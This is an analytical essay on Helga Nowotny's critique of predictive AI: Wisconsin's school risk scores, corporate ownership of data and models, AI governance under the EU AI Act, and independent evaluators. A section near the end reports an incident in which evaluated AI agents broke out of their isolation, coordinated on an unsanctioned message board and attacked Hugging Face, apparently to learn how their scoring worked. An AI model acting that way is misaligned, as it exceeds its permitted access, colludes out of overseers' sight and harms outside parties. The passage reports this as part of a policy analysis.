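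From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin scored public school pupils on their chance of finishing high school on time and labelled them low, moderate or high risk. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) checked the scores of about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, against fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. The labels sorted pupils well, but most of those labelled high risk still graduated. The scores also understated pupils' chances. Among white pupils given a chance of around 35%, about 80% graduated on time.

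The state wanted the high-risk label to bring pupils extra help and so become a self-negating prophecy. To test this, the researchers compared 1,888 pupils whose scores fell just either side of the cut-off, and who were therefore much alike apart from the label. The high-risk label went with a graduation rate 4.8 percentage points higher, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6, so the label may have helped, done nothing or done slight harm. The estimate also applies only to pupils near the cut-off. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes, nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores, so the study cannot separate the effect of the label from that of, say, tutoring.

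Perdomo and colleagues also argue that the state could have targeted help just as well without individual predictions, using only facts about schools and districts, such as their size and budget. Five schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts. This supports a point Nowotny could make more often, that scoring individual pupils can lead people to treat a school's problem as the pupil's. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a "Predicted" Life* (2023), two Black students call the label unmotivating and write that they proved the algorithm wrong.

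### Which claims hold up

The evidence supports the third claim as a possibility. It has now been proved that a prediction can worsen the outcome it forecasts and look more accurate as a result. How often this happens is unknown, and the Wisconsin estimate is some evidence against it. The first claim is too broad. People trust algorithms most when they haven't seen them fail and don't feel that their case needs personal attention. Many also rely on AI that they say they don't trust.

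The second claim has the weakest support. People who believe in horoscopes are more likely to believe AI predictions, but the one experiment that varied good and bad news found people less ready to believe the bad. No one has tested whether predictions make people feel in control, or Nowotny's central claim that people who believe a forecast about themselves come to live by it. Wisconsin had a decade of forecasts and could have studied this, but it sent the scores to administrators and counsellors, not to the pupils.

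## The case on corporate power and democratic oversight

Wisconsin ran its own scoring system, and outside researchers could compare the predictions with years of school records. Companies own most of the algorithms that Nowotny writes about, and they seldom allow such a check. She objects that owning data and algorithms has given a few firms power over research, public services and politics without voters' approval.

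### How ownership becomes power

Corporate power in predictive AI starts with a bargain that looks harmless. A user gets free maps and email, and the company gets a record of where she goes and whom she writes to. Her record alone is of little use, so she gives it up easily. But a company with hundreds of millions of such records can train an algorithm that no newcomer can match, and the better service then draws in more users. The result is a market with a handful of suppliers, which no user intended, even though each may have made a sensible choice.

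As legal owners, the companies can keep both the data and the algorithms secret. In her German preface, Nowotny calls it perverse that demands for more safety have made them even more secretive, on the argument that openness would help people exploit security gaps. That concern is sometimes real, because a company cannot recall a model once it has published it. But a company could show its methods to an inspector without publishing them, so the argument is a poor reason for keeping regulators out.

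Computing power and talent go to the companies with the most money. According to Nowotny, no university has the computing capacity or data of the large firms, and industry hires the best researchers so early that some universities fear for their teaching. Academics therefore can't verify the safety measures that companies announce, and they lose influence over which questions researchers ask. In the friction essay, Nowotny gives an example from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who thinks the industry undervalues human skill and builds AI to replace workers when it could build AI that makes them better at their jobs.

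After a few years, a hospital that gives a company patient data in return for AI software will have trained its staff and arranged its records around that software. Switching will then be expensive, so the company can dictate much of the next contract. Nowotny expects private firms to take over many health services that are now public.

### How good her evidence is

In the Flemish report, Nowotny writes that only a tenth of AI investment in the US and the EU comes from public sources. Two years later, in the friction essay, she writes that 90% of the funding for AI research is private, without limiting the claim to the US and the EU. She gives no source for either claim, and the two aren't equivalent, since investment pays for data centres and sales staff as well as research.

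Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics, allows a rough check of the first version. The United States put about $20.4 billion of public money into AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year. American private investment was $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. Even if all twelve years of public money are compared with that single year of private investment, the public share is under 7%, so her 90% is, if anything, too low for American investment. European governments committed about $3.7 billion over the same twelve years, including $1.6 billion from the United Kingdom, which has left the EU. Some of them are now spending faster; Germany, for example, made 40% of its commitments in 2024 alone.

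The claim about research remains unproven. Public contracts include purchases, the American total leaves out much of what states spend on professors' salaries, and the private total includes a great deal that is not research. A better figure for Nowotny's argument is the share of notable AI models made by companies, which Stanford HAI puts at over 90%. The makers of the most capable models also increasingly withhold the training code and the size of the dataset. Both facts directly support her on who builds AI and who withholds information about it. But open-source development continued to grow, so universities and hospitals have some alternatives.

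Nowotny's main example of successful corporate research is AlphaFold2, the Google DeepMind program that predicts how proteins fold. It has predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins, whereas a student might once have spent an entire PhD on one. She credits a team of statisticians, biologists, chemists and software engineers with unlimited computing power, and finds it hard to imagine a university doing anything similar so quickly. But the team also needed the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that thousands of scientists had filled over many years.

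The public benefited from this exchange because DeepMind chose to put the predicted structures online for free. But when the company published AlphaFold3 in 2024, it held back the code for six months and then released it for non-commercial use only. The scientists who had filled the archive had no say in either decision. The example is weaker on capacity than Nowotny suggests. Within a year of AlphaFold2's first public success, David Baker's group at the University of Washington had built a program that was nearly as accurate, though the group could learn from DeepMind's example.

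Nowotny sees the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a mass experiment. The program had more than a million users within a week, and she writes that nobody told them they were taking part in a trial. This is wrong about the users, because OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview and asked for feedback. Her complaint makes more sense for people who never signed up and whom no consent form could have covered, such as teachers whose pupils could suddenly use it to write their essays.

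For new medicines, societies handle this problem by requiring approval before sale, and Nowotny points out that generative AI had no such procedure. One would be hard to design, because a drug trial tests one substance against one disease, whereas people use a chatbot for thousands of purposes its makers never planned. Still, the public's position has not improved much since 2022. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, reports that a long-running Stanford study found the public has had little say.

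Nowotny warns of health-data contracts that leave public systems dependent on unfair terms, but she names no hospital or contract. A British case fits part of her description. In 2015 the Royal Free hospital trust in London agreed to give DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test Streams, an app that alerts doctors to kidney injury. The UK's data protection regulator ruled in 2017 that the trust had broken the law, partly because it had not properly informed the patients. The regulator blamed the public body that signed the agreement, which suggests that hospitals need better legal advice as well as more restrained suppliers. Streams did not use AI. Google announced in 2021 that it would shut the app down, which shows that hospitals also risk losing a supplier, whereas Nowotny fears suppliers that stay and raise their prices.

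### Citizens, users and the new Leviathan

Nowotny argues that companies have reduced citizens to users, who can take part only in ways the companies designed to maximise clicks and profit. A citizen who dislikes the terms can leave, as a user can, but can also vote, complain, join a party and help to change them.

Nowotny observes that the printing press strengthened the nation state by standardising languages, whereas AI concentrates economic power in a few international corporations. Citing the economic historian Carlota Perez, she notes that earlier technological upheavals also made a few investors very rich until governments stepped in. Governments have therefore recovered from this position before, though they cannot learn from that precedent how to do so now. They may find it harder if companies supply most of their information. Legislators have to ask companies about the newest models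 because the companies keep the details secret. According to Stanford HAI, industry's share of the witnesses who testify on AI has nearly tripled, from 13% to 37%, while academia's has fallen to 15%.

People may also hand over authority willingly. Decision-support software in public offices seems to offer a quick way to settle disagreements, and it draws on more information than any person or group has. Nowotny fears that it will become the "only objective arbiter". She compares it to the Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's 1651 image of a sovereign to whom citizens give up their right to govern themselves.

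Hobbes's citizens, however, knowingly agreed with one another to obey a ruler because they feared civil war, and they got protection in return. Nobody makes such an agreement when a welfare office buys software. A purchasing department transfers the authority, often without any debate, which is arguably worse. The comparison also draws attention to the machine, although on Nowotny's own account of ownership the authority would go to the firm that built it and the officials who configured it.

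Nowotny has remarked that growing numbers of people would prefer AI to politicians. The nearest evidence comes from *European Tech Insights*, a series of surveys by IE University in Spain. In 2019, a quarter of European respondents favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In 2021, 51% supported giving some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm, with 66% in favour in Spain and 69% against in Britain. The questions differed, so the figures don't show a trend. Many respondents may also have been expressing anger at politicians, since few people in rich countries say they are willing to trust AI.

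### What she proposes

Above all, Nowotny wants AI to become a public good. She uses the term in a political sense, to mean that everyone should benefit from AI and that governments should set the terms for collecting, processing and owning data, with citizens taking part. Economists use it for things like street lighting, which nobody can be stopped from using and which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. AI does not fit their definition, because companies can exclude people with a password and computing power runs short. The first three remedies below are the formal recommendations of the Flemish report, and the other two come from the German preface and the friction essay.

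| Remedy | What Nowotny specifies | What she leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A public campaign, "AI for citizens – citizens for AI" | Existing initiatives coordinate their teaching, map their audiences and share experience, within a framework that lasts three years and is renewable | Which body runs it, and what it costs |
| Basic research in AI | Funding in the style of the European Research Council, which backs projects that individual scientists propose | The budget, and who supplies the computing power |
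| Research on AI's effects on society | Topics that large companies are unlikely to take up, with attention to citizens' needs | Who pays, and whether companies must share data |
| New institutions and a new kind of lawmaking | Laws that keep changing as people gain experience with AI | Which institutions, with which powers |
| Appeal to human judgement | People can challenge an automated decision before a person | Who hears the appeal, and whether that person can overrule the system |

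The second recommendation fits her diagnosis badly. A typical European Research Council grant for one scientist is between €1.5 million and €2.5 million, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Spreading money over many small teams will not give any of them the computers that Nowotny says universities lack, unless governments also build shared computing centres. Such grants better suit her other aim of reviving promising lines of research that she thinks the field abandoned too early, since some of those may be cheap to revive.

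None of the three Flemish recommendations gives anyone the power to inspect an algorithm or refuse a contract. A citizen who has followed the campaign will better understand her hospital's agreement with a software company, but she still won't be able to change it. Nowotny agreed the recommendations with a steering committee after discussions with stakeholder groups, which may explain why they are much milder than the analysis that precedes them.

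An appeal to human judgement is a stronger safeguard. Nowotny insists that ethics is not a checklist, because what is fair depends on circumstances that an algorithm's precise instructions cannot anticipate, and an appeal lets somebody look at those circumstances. Since 2018, European data protection law has offered a version of this, a right to human intervention when a fully automated decision has serious effects. Nowotny worries that institutions will automate the appeals too. Appeals can also fail when a human reviews them. A clerk who has 200 files to review in a day and cannot see why the software refused a loan will mostly confirm the refusal.

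An appeal is one form of the friction that Nowotny wants to keep. She cites the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, who argues that the challenge is to find the right amount of friction for each application, but she offers no rule for finding it. Who has to wait matters at least as much as the amount of friction. Making a ministry wait a month before it buys a scoring system gives critics time to object, whereas making a poor family wait a month for a benefit does harm and protects nobody. Large companies can also survive delays that would ruin a start-up, so friction imposed carelessly could strengthen the firms that Nowotny wants to restrain.

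### Company warnings and the break-in at Hugging Face

In the friction essay, Nowotny calls company warnings of existential risk a "willful distraction" because the firms that issue them carry on with the work. Stoppel (2026), in *Warum warnen ausgerechnet KI-Konzerne vor der Apokalypse?*, reports that critics also see a calculation behind the warnings from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic that has little to do with real concern. Nowotny has been less consistent than "willful distraction" suggests. In her German preface, she found many of the reasons sensible in a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, but in the Flemish report of the same year, she quoted the letter as an example of irresponsible hype.

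The firms' continued work on AI is weak evidence that their warnings are insincere, because a company may believe both that the technology is dangerous and that a less careful rival will build it first. A warning can also be true even if the company has a self-interested reason for giving it.

A better reply is that we don't have to choose between addressing present harm and preventing future catastrophe. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. To keep it, people must be able to change their goals, notice what is happening and intervene in time. They also need enough capacity to cope with disturbances, and the parts of the system they rely on must work toward roughly the same goals. By this definition, AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose control, even if no machine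 gains it. A hospital that cannot leave its supplier has lost some control, and so has an army that cannot stop its own drones. Both need a way to see what the system is doing and to switch it off, so work on one problem can help with the other.

Events in July 2026 further challenged Nowotny's view. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the scoring worked, rather than stealing the answers.

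This contradicts two things Nowotny has written, though it was far from the end of humanity. In 2023 she placed AI that escapes human control in a "faraway and hypothetical future". In the friction essay, she assumed that algorithms released from the laboratory "will do as instructed". She also argues that machines depend on people for energy and maintenance, which is still true but did not help Hugging Face.

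The incident supports her political argument much better than her forecast. A company ran an experiment that affected an outsider who had not agreed to it, which is a more serious form of her complaint about ChatGPT, and it took an outside body to give an independent account of what the agents did. In *AI's existential crisis*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argue that the public pays for AI and, when its makers themselves describe it as an existential danger, should ask for more in return than a growing economy. Nowotny could say the same without deciding whether the warnings are sincere, because a company that calls its own product a danger to humanity gives outsiders a reason to inspect it.

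### Oversight at the end of 2026

In October 2025, Nowotny wrote that an overarching framework for governing AI was lacking. That was true globally, but the European Union's AI Act had been in force for more than a year. Its bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of the training data. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026.

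The rules for high-risk uses matter more for the people in Nowotny's argument. They cover credit scores and probably medical software like the program that scored Ruth, the teacher at risk of diabetes. The Act originally set start dates of August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring and August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. The technical standards were late, and companies had lobbied for a pause. Nowotny had asked for laws that change with experience, but this proposal came before anyone had experience with the rules.

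The Act gives officials the power to demand documents and impose fines, which Nowotny's recommendations do not. But it is mainly a product safety law. It sets rules for how banks run credit scores, but it doesn't change who owns the data or provide universities with computers or hospitals with better contracts.

Some companies have arranged for outside evaluation themselves. Anthropic (October 2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. The company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

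This partly answers Nowotny's complaint that outsiders cannot check companies' safety promises, and the six can do so without their own computing centre. But unlike bank examiners, who work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its conduct, METR has no legal powers. It is a non-profit organisation, and it is inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.
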